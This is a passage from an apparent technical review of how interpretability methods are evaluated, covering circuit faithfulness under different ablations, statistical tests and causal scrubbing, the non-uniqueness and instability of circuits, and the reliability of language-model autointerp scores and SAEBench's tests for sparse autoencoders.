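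The replacement value can also push the model toward a particular answer. Miller and colleagues tested a circuit in Pythia-2.8B that recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. When they ablated the entire model with average activations, its accuracy was about 33%, the same as guessing. When they instead used activations from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, accuracy fell to 0%, because those activations carried information about the wrong sport. The circuit also scored 0% under the second ablation. This doesn't refute the work of the researchers who proposed the circuit, because they wanted to locate factual recall rather than find the full circuit.

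A circuit's score also depends on the prompts. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) searched for circuits in GPT-2 on one version of the task, keeping 5% of the edges, and scored them on other versions. A circuit found on ordinary two-person sentences scored 0.07 on those sentences and −0.62 on sentences with three people. Another, found on sentences that name the recipient first, scored −0.12 on those sentences and 0.20 on sentences with the opposite order. Circuits this small and inaccurate are weak evidence about good circuits, but the sign changes show that a score on one template may poorly predict the score on another.

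### Statistical tests

The criteria also lacked thresholds for deciding whether 87% is high enough or a 1% effect large enough. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) replaced the criteria with statistical tests and applied these to six published circuits. Two were synthetic, in models built to run a known program, and the other four came from trained models.

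Shi and colleagues' equivalence test compares the circuit with the model on each prompt. If the two are equivalent, each should do better about half the time, and the test allows 40–60%. The independence test removes the circuit and checks whether the remaining network's performance still varies with that of the intact model. If it does, some of the relevant information lies outside the circuit. The minimality test adds random paths to the circuit, which are assumed to be useless, and measures the effect of removing one of the added edges. An edge of the original circuit counts as unnecessary if removing it has no more effect than that.

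The synthetic circuits passed all three tests, which suggests that the tests can be passed. Of two circuits from very small models, one for continuing repeated sequences passed independence and minimality, and one for completing Python documentation passed only minimality. The two circuits from GPT-2 small, the Mary and John circuit and one for a task called Greater-Than, failed all three. In Greater-Than, the model completes a phrase such as "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the edges from the Mary and John circuit, and about 50% from the Greater-Than circuit, without making either less faithful.

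A circuit can fail these tests without being badly wrong. If its logit difference were even slightly too low on every prompt, it would lose every comparison and fail the equivalence test. The minimality test removes one edge while everything else stays in place, so it would reject a correct circuit containing two working copies of the same mechanism. Wang and colleagues designed their minimality criterion to accept such circuits, and GPT-2 small is known to have backup heads. Passing is also limited evidence, because Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a real difference.

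An easier test compares a circuit with random ones. The two GPT-2 circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model. Surprisingly, in both GPT-2 tasks, ablating the whole model did less damage than ablating only the proposed circuit when the replacement activations came from altered prompts. This did not happen with zero-ablation, and Shi and colleagues concluded that the damage caused by removing a circuit is not enough to judge it.

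### Causal scrubbing

The tests described so far check which components matter but not what they do, so a circuit can pass all of them with the wrong description attached. In 2022 Redwood Research published a stricter method, *Causal Scrubbing*, which treats an explanation as a claim about which activations researchers can swap without changing the model's behaviour. They make every swap the explanation permits and check whether the behaviour stays the same.

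Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a component that supposedly detects whether a number is even. If it does only that, a researcher who runs the model on 10 but inserts the component's activation from 4 should get the same output. A different output would mean that the component passes on something besides evenness.

Wang and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind on the heads that detect the repeated name. They believed that these heads pass on the position of the name's first occurrence, not the name. When they inserted activations from sentences that repeated a different name in the same position, the logit difference hardly changed. Inserting activations with altered position information reduced it nearly as much as patching the next group of heads in the circuit. This evidence is much more specific than the 87%, because it supports a claim about what information the heads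 pass on.

Full causal scrubbing makes such swaps both inside and outside the circuit. It also treats each path from input to output separately, so the same head can receive different replacements on different paths. The number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, and Miller and colleagues left the method out of their experiments because it is often intractable. Researchers mostly kept using simpler tests that drop the description of each component and check only whether a path matters.

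Causal scrubbing also needs a separate measure of how informative an explanation is. An explanation in which every detail of every activation matters allows no swaps, so it passes without explaining anything.

### Several explanations with perfect scores

*Have Faith in Faithfulness*, a 2024 paper on automated circuit discovery, acknowledged that many circuits may be equally faithful, but expected one that was both faithful and complete to be "relatively unique". Researchers can check this fully only in networks small enough for them to list every candidate circuit.

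In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. When run alone, 85 of the network's circuits computed XOR perfectly. The researchers then interpreted these circuits by assigning each neuron a logic gate consistent with its activations. Each circuit had about 536 such interpretations on average, giving some 45,500 explanations of the network in total.

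They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and searching for neurons that might implement it. An algorithm passed this causal test if intervening on the neurons had the same effect as changing the matching variable in the algorithm. Both algorithms they tried passed perfectly, and together they could be placed in the network in 159 different ways. As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training the network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but only up to four tasks.

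*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an even smaller example that shows where the ambiguity comes from. An input $X$ is copied to two nodes, $A$ and $B$, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. The table shows the output for $X = 1$, with any node outside the circuit set to 0.

| | Full model | Circuit $A$ | Circuit $B$ | Circuit $A$ and $B$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
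| Set $A$ to 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Set $B$ to 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Without interventions, all three circuits are perfectly faithful. Preferring smaller circuits excludes the correct one and leaves the other two tied. Intervening on single nodes removes the ambiguity, since only the circuit with both nodes matches the model in every row. Wang and colleagues' completeness criterion would pick the same circuit, so the ambiguity in this example comes from testing faithfulness alone. The XOR network is harder because the 159 placements had already passed an intervention test, although that test intervened only on the neurons matched to a variable. Méloux and colleagues suggest that stricter criteria could also require an explanation to account for the parts it leaves out.

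Méloux and colleagues admit that networks with a handful of neurons may be a poor guide to language models, but they add that anyone who thinks the problem disappears at scale should show why. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect the problem to persist. The number of possible circuits grows so fast with a model's size that some very different ones must produce nearly identical outputs. If the model's answer leads the alternatives by a clear margin, the small differences in output don't change the prediction. The proof concerns only faithfulness, however, and many of these circuits might fail a completeness test.

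*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) looked for alternative circuits in pretrained language models from three families. Listing every circuit in such a model is impossible, so the study tested every subset of the neurons that a researcher would report for a question. Alternatives were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

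Whether this matters depends on what the explanation is for. Several explanations can be equally good for predicting a model's behaviour. Wang and colleagues reasoned from their circuit that a second mention of "Mary" should confuse the model, and adding one raised the rate at which the model preferred the wrong name from 0.7% to 23%. A different circuit that also relied on detecting repeated names would have led to the same prediction. But someone who wants to remove a behaviour by disabling its circuit has to know about every copy of that circuit.

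### Stability under new data

A circuit is an estimate from a sample of prompts, so it should come with an error bar. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much circuits change from sample to sample. They used bootstrap resampling, which draws prompts at random from the original dataset, with repeats allowed, to make a new dataset of the same size. For each of 100 such datasets they repeated the search for a circuit. They then measured how much any two of the resulting circuits, with edge sets $S$ and $T$, overlap. Their measure, the Jaccard index, is

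$$\frac{|S \cap T|}{|S \cup T|}$$

The Jaccard index is the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. It averaged 0.56 over three models and three tasks, including the Mary and John sentences. Two circuits of equal size with that score share about 72% of their edges. On average, the circuits gave a different answer from the model on 44% of inputs, so part of the instability may come from a search that was finding poor circuits. Rewording the prompts changed the circuits less, with an average index of 0.80.

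Some of the variation comes from the model itself. In GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues computed the exact effect of each edge on each input, and the standard deviation was often about half the mean. Automated searches usually save time by estimating these effects from gradients, and the standard deviation of the estimates often exceeded the mean. Small differences in the estimates then change which edges the search keeps, which produces different circuits.

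The search settings affected which circuit was found even more than the data did. On the Greater-Than task in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, two variants of the same method returned circuits with a Jaccard index of 0.086, meaning they shared less than 9% of their combined edges. Their error rates were 19% and 20%, so a researcher would have had no reason to prefer either circuit based on faithfulness.

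Méloux and colleagues propose calling a circuit stable only if its average Jaccard index under bootstrap resampling is above 0.8, a threshold they describe as tentative. They caution that instability doesn't prove that several explanations are valid, since more data or better estimates might reduce the instability. Their index treats all edges alike, so a circuit with a stable core but changing minor edges would score badly. *CircuitKIT* already repeats each search on three samples and reports the Jaccard index together with faithfulness. *Certified Circuits* (2026) proposes a guarantee that a circuit will stay the same under limited changes to the dataset.

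### Fixing the ablation and the comparison input

Researchers who defend faithfulness scores can reply that much of this disagreement is only apparent. A score has a definite meaning once a researcher has fixed the ablation and the comparison input, and scores under different ablations do not contradict each other because they measure different things.

Miller and colleagues themselves supply the best evidence for this reply. They studied a tiny transformer that researchers had compiled from a program, so they knew its mechanism exactly. At each position, the program outputs the share of characters so far that are the letter x. One edge in the model carries only information about token positions. Zero-ablation destroys this information, so the circuit needs the edge. Resample ablation replaces it with information from another input, where the positions are the same, so the circuit works without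 the edge. Earlier work had tested search algorithms that relied on resampling but had treated the zero-ablation circuit as the correct answer, so the algorithms appeared to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues compared the results with the resample-ablation circuit instead, all three algorithms recovered it perfectly.

In the Mary and John sentences, likewise, averaging over similar sentences preserves the information that a name should come next, so the circuit explains how the model chooses between names. Zero-ablation destroys that information, so the circuit must also include whatever makes the model predict a name. Both circuits are reasonable to study.

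Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether fixing the ablation is enough. They compared pairs of same-size circuits and scored faithfulness by how closely each circuit's output probabilities matched the model's. They then checked how often each circuit gave the model's answer on new prompts. Both measurements used resample ablation. Among circuits found by four automated methods in pretrained models, the circuit with the higher faithfulness score matched the model's answers less often in 13–24% of pairs.

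Part of this comes from a difference between measures. A circuit can match the model's probabilities closely and still get a near-tie wrong, as Geng and colleagues acknowledge. In a separate experiment, they made the pairs themselves by swapping some components of published circuits for others. Under resampling, the circuit with the better faithfulness score was the worse one in only 4–8% of these pairs in pretrained models, and the average loss was 1 to 4 percentage points of agreement. When they scored faithfulness with zero-ablation instead and left the check on new prompts unchanged, the rate on Greater-Than rose from 4% to 53%, with an average loss of about 26 points. Using one ablation throughout therefore removes most of the worst errors, but researchers also have to fix the measure of similarity.

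Geng and colleagues attribute the remaining errors partly to ablation itself, because it gives the circuit's components inputs they would never receive in the intact model. They took 100 pairs with persistent errors and restored some of the intact model's signals, which corrected the ranking in 96. They had selected these pairs, so the result shows that such inputs can cause errors but not how often they do.

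The reply therefore justifies comparing circuits. Two circuits scored under the same ablation, on the same prompts and by the same measure can be ranked, with some errors. It doesn't solve the problem of uniqueness, since the 85 perfect XOR circuits all passed under one fixed procedure, and it doesn't settle which procedure to use. Miller and colleagues advise researchers to decide which task they mean and describe their ablation precisely, while Méloux and colleagues advise them to vary the intervention and see which parts of the circuit survive. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) gives a reason to do both. It varied seven defensible choices in the analysis, and the resulting circuits were not interchangeable, even in their behaviour.

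## Scoring explanations with a language model

Most circuit scores test which components matter but not the descriptions attached to them. Descriptions are more important for SAEs, because an unlabelled latent explains nothing. A dictionary may hold more than a hundred thousand latents, too many for people to label and check, so researchers have one language model write the descriptions and another test them. This produces the autointerp score, which Karvonen and colleagues include among the eight tests in SAEBench.

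### From activating texts to a score

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the procedure in *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (2023), in which GPT-4 described neurons of GPT-2. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues adapted it to SAEs in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024). They ran a model on ten million tokens of web text and recorded where each latent was active. For each latent they took 40 short passages in which it was active, marked the active tokens, and asked Llama 3.1 70B what the passages had in common. One latent was active on phrases such as "were forced to retreat" and "want to quickly circle back", and Llama described it as words for movement or change that often indicate a return or reversal. A language model acting as judge then used the description to predict where the latent would be active in other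 passages.

The description depends on which passages the first model sees. When Paulo and colleagues showed it only the passages that activated one latent most strongly, it described the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects. When they showed it passages from the latent's whole range of activity, it gave a broader description that also covered buffs and the television character Buffy. The broader description was more accurate, scoring 93% compared with 74%. For another latent, which responded to food and leftovers, the passages that activated it most strongly produced the better description, scoring 89% compared with 54%.

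Bills and colleagues scored descriptions by simulation. The judge predicts how active the neuron is on every token, and the score is the correlation between the predictions and the true activations:

$$r = \frac{\sum_{s,t}(a_{st}-\bar a)(\hat a_{st}-\bar{\hat a})}{\sqrt{\sum_{s,t}(a_{st}-\bar a)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{s,t}(\hat a_{st}-\bar{\hat a})^2}}$$

Here $a_{st}$ is the true activation on token $t$ of text $s$, $\hat a_{st}$ is the judge's prediction, and the bars denote averages over all tokens.

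Paulo and colleagues proposed detection, in which the language model only answers yes or no for each text. The score is the share of correct answers. Half the texts activate the latent and half are controls on which it is inactive, so guessing gives 0.5. They argue that yes-or-no answers lose little information, because a latent is inactive almost everywhere and most of the variation is in whether it is active at all. They estimated that scoring 100,000 latents with Llama 70B would cost about $590 by detection and at least $3,600 by simulation.

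Detection and simulation scores often disagree. Their rank correlation over 800 descriptions was 0.44, although they agreed about equally well with human ratings of a smaller set (0.59 and 0.60 respectively). A third score, fuzzing, agreed best with the human ratings, at 0.69. In fuzzing, the judge sees a text with some tokens marked and decides whether those tokens fit the description. One latent, described as URLs containing query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation, because the judge could recognise such URLs but couldn't tell which part of them activated the latent.

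All three scores test when a latent is active, not how it affects the model's output. Paulo and colleagues found a latent that made Gemma 2 9B write words associated with reputation, but its description in terms of input text scored only 0.6 on detection. For such latents, they built a separate score that measures whether text written under steering makes the description easier to guess.

### A broad description on ten texts

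Suppose a latent is active only on text about goalkeepers. One model describes it correctly, and another describes it as "sport". The judge sees five texts about goalkeepers and five controls, and applies each description without error.

| | "Goalkeepers" | "Sport" |
|---|---|---|
| Five texts about goalkeepers | 5 right | 5 right |
| Random controls: a recipe, a court ruling, computer code, a weather forecast, a hotel review | 5 right | 5 right |
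| **Score with random controls** | **10/10** | **10/10** |
| Related controls: a tennis final, a marathon, a striker's transfer, a cricket score, a cycling race | 5 right | 0 right |
| **Score with related controls** | **10/10** | **5/10** |

With random controls the two descriptions tie. With related ones, the broad description does no better than guessing.

Random controls will rarely expose the mistake. If one text in 1,000 activates the latent and 20 in 1,000 are about sport, five random controls will include a text about sport only about 9% of the time. But a researcher who used the label "sport" to predict when the latent activates on ordinary text would be right about only one in every 20 texts about sport. These proportions are realistic, since Paulo and colleagues report that most latents are active on less than 0.1% of their data. They recognised the problem and suggested drawing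 controls from texts that activate latents with similar directions, but their own scores used random controls.

The same weakness makes feature absorption hard to detect. Only a control text about a pig could show that the "mammal" latent does not activate on pigs, and random selection would rarely pick one. A researcher who trusted the label and steered the model with this latent might blame the SAE for a failure caused by the inaccurate description.

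### SAEs with random parts

If a high autointerp score shows that training has found something meaningful, an SAE with random parts should score much lower. Korznikov and colleagues tested this with three baselines, each of which trains some of the SAE and restricts the rest:

- The Frozen Decoder keeps every latent's direction at its random starting value.
- The Soft-Frozen Decoder lets each direction move, but only while its cosine similarity to the starting value stays at 0.8 or above.
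- The Frozen Encoder keeps the encoder's random weights, so training can adjust when a latent switches on only by moving its threshold.

They trained these SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, with about 74,000 latents each, and used detection to score 200 latents from each one. GPT-4o-mini wrote the descriptions and judged 50 activating and 50 random texts for every latent. The fully trained BatchTopK SAE scored 0.90, and the Soft-Frozen version scored 0.88.

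This is weaker evidence than it looks, because autointerp depends only on when a latent is active. The encoder determines that, and the Soft-Frozen baseline has a freely trained encoder. Its directions aren't very random either. A unit vector with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting value can have a component of 0.6 in a learned direction, because $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the encoder instead, only about 30% of the latents scored above 0.7. An SAE with no training does even worse, with a median detection score of 0.54 in Paulo and colleagues' tests, against 0.74 for a trained SAE. The score therefore responds to training, but a high value doesn't show that the latents' directions are right.

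Korznikov and colleagues ran the same comparison on two other tests. Sparse probing finds the latent that best separates texts with a concept from texts without it, and measures how well that latent classifies new texts. Causal editing swaps latent values between two inputs to change one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others, such as the language people speak there. The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12.

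| | Fully trained | Soft-Frozen Decoder | Frozen Decoder | Frozen Encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Sparse probing | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

No single baseline matches the trained SAE on every test, and the one that comes closest on probing is far behind on editing. Korznikov and colleagues repeated these two tests with three seeds, on two layers of Gemma and one of Llama-3-8B. The fully trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. Training usually helps, but less than one would expect if the tests measured whether an SAE had found the model's own features. Korznikov and colleagues attribute the baselines' success on probing to the size of the dictionary, since among tens of thousands of latents some will match a concept by chance. The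 editing result is harder to explain. When they tightened the Soft-Frozen limit from 0.8 to 0.95, which leaves little room to learn new directions, the editing score fell only from 0.73 to 0.68.

They present the baselines as a minimum check for new SAE designs and say they are criticizing the evaluation methods, not SAEs themselves. They ran the autointerp comparison only once, so they have no estimate of how much the gap between 0.90 and 0.88 would vary between runs.

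### The same latents under different pipelines

A gap that small may be within the noise. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored up to 267 latents at a time in SAEs for Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, then changed one part of the procedure and scored them again. They measured stability by the intraclass correlation:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

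The first variance is between different latents, and the second is between repeated scores of the same latent. If every latent kept its score, the ICC would be 1. If repeated scores of one latent varied as much as scores of different latents, it would be about 0. By convention, values below 0.5 are poor. Detection, the most stable of the four scores they tested, gave these results:

| What changed | Pythia-160M | Apertus-8B |
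|---|---|---|
| Random choice of activating texts | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Source of the texts | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| Model that writes the description | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Wording of the description | 0.82 | 0.93 |

Detection scores hardly change when the description is reworded, which suggests that the judge responds to its meaning, but they depend heavily on which texts the researcher draws. Simulation scores were even more sensitive to the choice of texts, with an ICC slightly below zero on both models. Fuzzing scores were unstable even under rewording, with ICCs of 0.24 and 0.27, although they agreed well with human ratings in Paulo and colleagues' study.

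Some of the variation between text sources may reflect real differences in how latents behave, since a latent for computer code should behave differently on Wikipedia. But scores were also unstable between the Pile and C4, which are both collections of general text, and latents specialising in one kind of text doesn't explain this well.

Van der Ben and colleagues also found that, for every score and both models, the four pipeline choices together accounted for more variance than the choice of SAE design (BatchTopK, Matryoshka or standard). SAE design accounted for at most 11% of the variance, for detection on Apertus-8B, where the source of the texts accounted for 50%. Van der Ben and colleagues kept the judge and the layer fixed throughout, and they call their variance estimates approximate.

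How much this matters depends on how the scores are used. Random errors in single latents partly cancel in an average, and the mean detection score on Pythia-160M varied only between 0.655 and 0.688 across four text sources. The errors are a bigger problem for choosing the most interpretable latents to study or steer with, because the ten best latents under one random draw overlapped with the ten best under another about as much as two random lists would. Close comparisons between SAEs are also unreliable. The difference of 0.02 between Korznikov and colleagues' trained and Soft-Frozen SAEs is smaller than the shift between text sources, and Chanin's audit found further noise between training seeds.

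As a remedy, van der Ben and colleagues ask researchers to repeat the scoring on several random draws and report either the ICC or the overlap between the lists of top latents. They also want papers to name the text source, the sampling method, the number of draws and the model that wrote the descriptions. Repeating the scoring would reveal unstable scores, but it can miss wrong ones, since the label "sport" would pass on every draw with random controls.

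### Scoring without reading

The test texts can also reveal the correct answers. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined fuzzing results stored on Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts SAE latents and their descriptions. The activating examples there are 17-token passages cut around the point where the latent is most active, so the peak nearly always falls on the ninth token, and that token is marked. In the control examples, the ninth token is almost never marked. On 500 random latents of a GPT-2 small SAE, a rule that ignores both the description and the text and answers "yes" whenever the ninth token is marked was 97.9% accurate, averaged over activating and control examples. The language-model judges were 83.8% accurate.

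Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the site's code and had to infer which version the site had used. If the controls' marks had fallen at random positions, the rule's score would drop to 88.0%. But a second rule uses only the number of marked tokens, so their positions don't affect its score of 96.9%.

Simulation has a different shortcut. OpenAI's test sets mix the texts that activate a neuron most with random ones, so a judge can score well by recognising which texts are active without finding the active tokens. Take two texts of four tokens, with activations of 0, 0, 8, 0 in the first and all zeros in the second. A judge who predicts 1 for every token of the first text and 0 for every token of the second has located nothing, but the correlation is 0.38. In general, a judge who knows only each text's average activation scores

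$$\eta = \frac{\sigma_{\text{texts}}}{\sigma_{\text{tokens}}}$$

where $\sigma_{\text{tokens}}$ is the standard deviation of the true activations over all tokens, and $\sigma_{\text{texts}}$ is the standard deviation that remains when each token's activation is replaced by the average for its text. On 400 neurons from OpenAI's release, $\eta$ averaged 0.288, while GPT-4's published simulations scored 0.160. Even a rule that predicted activity on the first five texts in each file, where OpenAI had put the most activating ones, scored 0.227, although Chen chose this rule after seeing the data.

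These results show that a shortcut exists, but not that judges use it. Only 16 stored examples per judge could test this, because the ninth-token rule gave the right answer on the rest. In those 16, the language models rarely followed the rule. Chen also scored 49 latents with a commercial judge called Jev, on the stored passages and on passages cut at random points. Scores were higher on the stored passages for 44 of the latents, but the latents ranked similarly on both sets (rank correlation 0.73). On the randomly cut passages, Jev scored 0.331 with the real descriptions and 0.013 when Chen shuffled the descriptions between latents, so it was clearly using them.

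The danger is greater for judges trained on such data. A small scorer that Chen trained without descriptions reached 83% of the score it reached when trained with them.

Chen recommends reporting every score beside the score of the best rule that ignores the description and the score for shuffled descriptions. Cutting passages at random points removes the ninth-token clue. The marks would stop being a clue only if they followed the same distribution in activating and control texts. Any rule that uses only the marks would then score exactly 50%. Chen proves this but has not built such a test set. Plain detection shows unmarked text, so it avoids the clues from marks, but it still has the problem of easy controls.

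### Contrasting stories

One response is to do without a judge. Gulko, Peng and Kumar (2025), in *CE-Bench*, had GPT-4.1 write 5,000 pairs of stories about 1,000 subjects, each pair describing a subject and its opposite. For "computer", one story follows a machine that solves every problem instantly, and the other a device that can't add two numbers. If $V_1$ and $V_2$ are the latents' average activations on the two stories, the benchmark computes

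$$C = \max |V_1 - V_2|, \qquad I = \max |(V_1 + V_2) - \overline{(V_1 + V_2)}|$$

after rescaling the differences. The bar denotes the average over all pairs, and each maximum is taken over the latents. $C$ is high if some latent separates the two stories, and $I$ is high if some latent reacts unusually strongly to the subject. The final score is $C + I - 0.25S$, where $S$ is a penalty based on the SAE's sparsity.

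No language model acts as a judge, so the same SAE always gets the same score, and prompt wording can't affect that score. The paired stories also provide a closer contrast than a recipe and a court ruling would. Across 48 SAEs, the score had a rank correlation of 0.71 with SAEBench's autointerp scores.

However, Gulko and colleagues chose the weight of 0.25 to maximise agreement with autointerp, so the correlation of 0.71 is not an independent test. Without the sparsity penalty, the correlation was 0.55. This agreement is also weak support if autointerp itself is in doubt.

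CE-Bench doesn't answer the original question either, because it never tests a description. It shows that some latent reacts to the difference between two stories, which may be a difference in tone or vocabulary as much as in meaning. Taking the maximum over the whole dictionary also favours large SAEs, because they are more likely to contain such a latent. The 65,000-latent SAEs did score highest, and Gulko and colleagues think this is because wide SAEs separate concepts better. Testing an SAE with random weights would help to distinguish the two explanations, but they did not do this.

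### Human annotations as the answer key

For some concepts, human labels already exist to check latents against. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) used two labelled image collections, one of birds with attributes such as breast pattern and one of everyday scenes with lists of objects. They trained SAEs on the outputs of two vision models, CLIP and DINOv2, and looked for latents that were active on the same images that people had given a particular label.

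The matching score is the F1 between a label and the latents matched to it, averaged over labels. A label can have up to three latents and counts as detected if any of them is active. The method adds latents one at a time, choosing each to cover cases the others miss, and stops when F1 no longer improves. This can make up for absorption, since a latent for "mammal, except pigs" and one for "pig" together cover all mammals. But a label can also score well even if no single latent matches it well.

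A latent could match "spotted breast" only because spotted birds tend to sit in front of leaves. Klotz and colleagues therefore used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differ in one attribute, and removed failed edits by hand. Their second measure, TAPAScore, checks whether the matched latents respond:

$$\text{TAPAScore} = \Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{rem}}$$

Each $\Delta$ is the share of pairs in which a label's latents switch on after the edit, minus the share in which they switch off. Suppose 100 edits turn a plain breast into a spotted one. If the latents for "spotted" switch on in 40 pairs and off in 5, $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ is 0.35. If the latents for "plain" switch off in 30 and never switch on, $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ is −0.30, and the score is 0.65.

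The edits revealed errors that matching missed. In TopK SAEs trained on the bird images, matching scores mostly rose as the dictionary grew, but TAPAScore peaked early and then fell sharply. A larger dictionary has more latents that correlate with a label by chance. Klotz and colleagues correct the matching score for this by subtracting the score of an untrained SAE of the same size.

They also checked whether each measure could distinguish trained SAEs from an untrained one and from random activations. Matching dropped clearly in both cases, and TAPAScore fell almost to zero. Three existing measures did worse. One, based on the similarity of the images that activate a latent, hardly changed. Another failed on the birds but not on the scenes. The third, which compares each data point's neighbourhood before and after encoding, scored the untrained SAE above the trained ones.

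Annotations give this approach a fixed standard that does not depend on a judge or a random draw. But a latent for something nobody labelled gets no credit, and careless labels make both scores unreliable. The check against untrained SAEs is also fairly easy to pass. Klotz and colleagues did not include autointerp in it, but autointerp would probably have passed, given the gap between 0.54 and 0.74 that Paulo and colleagues found. The partly trained baselines of Korznikov and colleagues are much harder to tell from a real SAE, and nobody has yet reported how they score on matching or TAPAScore.

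## SAEBench: eight tests for sparse autoencoders

Reconstruction, sparsity and autointerp scores each cover one aspect of an SAE, and an SAE with a bad dictionary can do well on any of them. Karvonen and colleagues saw no single ideal metric, so they combined eight imperfect ones in SAEBench and ran all eight on the same SAEs. The tests also had to be fast enough to run routinely. On one RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card, they take about 110 minutes in total for an SAE with 16,000 latents, after two and a half hours of preparation that can be reused for later SAEs.

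| Group | What a good SAE does | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | Preserves the model's behaviour | Loss recovered, read against L0 |
| Interpretability | Has latents that people can describe | Autointerp |
| Concept detection | Has single latents that match known concepts | Sparse probing, absorption |
| Disentanglement | Keeps independent concepts in separate latents | Unlearning, RAVEL, SCR, TPP |

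The first two groups use loss recovered and a version of detection. For each latent, the autointerp judge sees four activating texts and ten random ones, so a judge that always answered "no" would be right about 71% of the time.

### Concept detection

Sparse probing tests whether a few latents are enough to recognise a human-labelled concept. To test the concept "this biography describes a nurse", the benchmark averages each latent's strength over the tokens of each biography, then picks the $k$ latents whose averages differ most between nurses' biographies and the others. It trains a logistic regression on those $k$ averages and measures its accuracy on new biographies. SAEBench repeats this for 35 yes-or-no tasks about professions, product reviews, human languages, programming languages and news topics.

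Karvonen and colleagues tried $k$ = 1, 2 and 5, and concentrated on 1 because a single latent is easiest to interpret. All their SAEs clearly exceeded the 65% accuracy of a probe on a single coordinate of the raw activation. But the SAEs' scores fell within a narrow range, so this test did little to distinguish one design from another.

The absorption score looks for gaps in a latent that seems to match its concept. It uses first letters, like the experiment in which a latent for "starts with S" was inactive on "short". A probe trained on the model's activations supplies a direction $p$ for "starts with S", and sparse probing finds the main latent for that letter. If adding a second latent raises the F1 score by more than 0.03, it counts as a main latent too. The benchmark then measures how much each group of latents contributes along $p$:

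$$P_S = \sum_{i \in S} a_i\, d_i \cdot p, \qquad \text{absorption} = \frac{P_{\text{abs}}}{P_{\text{abs}} + P_{\text{main}}}$$

Here $a_i$ is a latent's strength, $d_i$ is its direction, and the absorbing latents are the others that contribute positively. If the main latent contributes 1 on "short" and the "short" latent contributes 3, the absorption is 0.75. A token counts only if the probe classifies it correctly. Its absorption is 0 if the main latents supply all of the "starts with S" direction in the model's activation. SAEBench reports one minus the average absorption over tokens, so higher is better.

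The original test counted absorption only when a single latent took over completely. It also relied on ablation, which stops working in later layers once the model has moved the letter information to another token. The new version detects partial and shared absorption at any layer. It is more permissive, because at the default settings any active latent with even a small positive component along $p$ counts as absorbing, and some of that overlap may be accidental.

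### Disentanglement

The unlearning test checks whether one kind of knowledge can be removed from a model without damaging the rest. It finds latents that are often active on text about dangerous biology but rarely on Wikipedia articles. Whenever one of these latents is active, the test sets it to a large negative value. The altered model then answers biology questions from the WMDP-bio benchmark and questions about history, geography, computer science and ageing. The test uses only questions that the unaltered model answers correctly regardless of the order of the options.

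SAEBench tries 16 settings for each SAE, keeps only those that leave accuracy on the other subjects above 99%, and takes the lowest biology accuracy among them. Suppose one setting cuts biology accuracy to 40% and accuracy on the other subjects to 95%, while another cuts biology accuracy to 70% and accuracy on the other subjects to 99.5%. Only the second setting qualifies, so the SAE's result is 70%.

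RAVEL tests whether a researcher can change one fact about an entity without changing others. Huang and colleagues introduced it in *RAVEL* (2024) to compare five families of interpretability methods on Llama2-7B. In SAEBench's version, the SAE encodes the token "Paris" in one prompt and "Tokyo" in another. A trained mask selects which latents to copy from Tokyo to Paris, and the model then continues with the altered activation. It should now place Paris in Japan but still complete "People in Paris speak the language" with "French". The Cause score measures how often the intended fact changes, and the Isolation score measures how often the other facts stay the same. The final score is their average.

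In the ideal case, copying every latent would make the model say that Paris is in Japan, but also that its people speak Japanese. That would give a Cause score of 1 and an Isolation score of 0. Copying nothing would reverse the two scores. The average is 0.5 in either case, so only the amount above 0.5 shows any separation of the facts. A supervised method that learns its own directions for each fact scored 0.87, while Chanin measured 0.71 for a publicly released SAE trained on Gemma-2-2B.

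Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) and Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) come from an earlier paper by Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*. For SCR, a researcher trains a classifier to tell professors from nurses, using only biographies of male professors and female nurses. The classifier learns to rely partly on gender. The researcher then trains a second probe on gender itself and scores each latent by its contribution to that probe:

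$$I = (d \cdot w)\,(\bar a_{\text{female}} - \bar a_{\text{male}})$$

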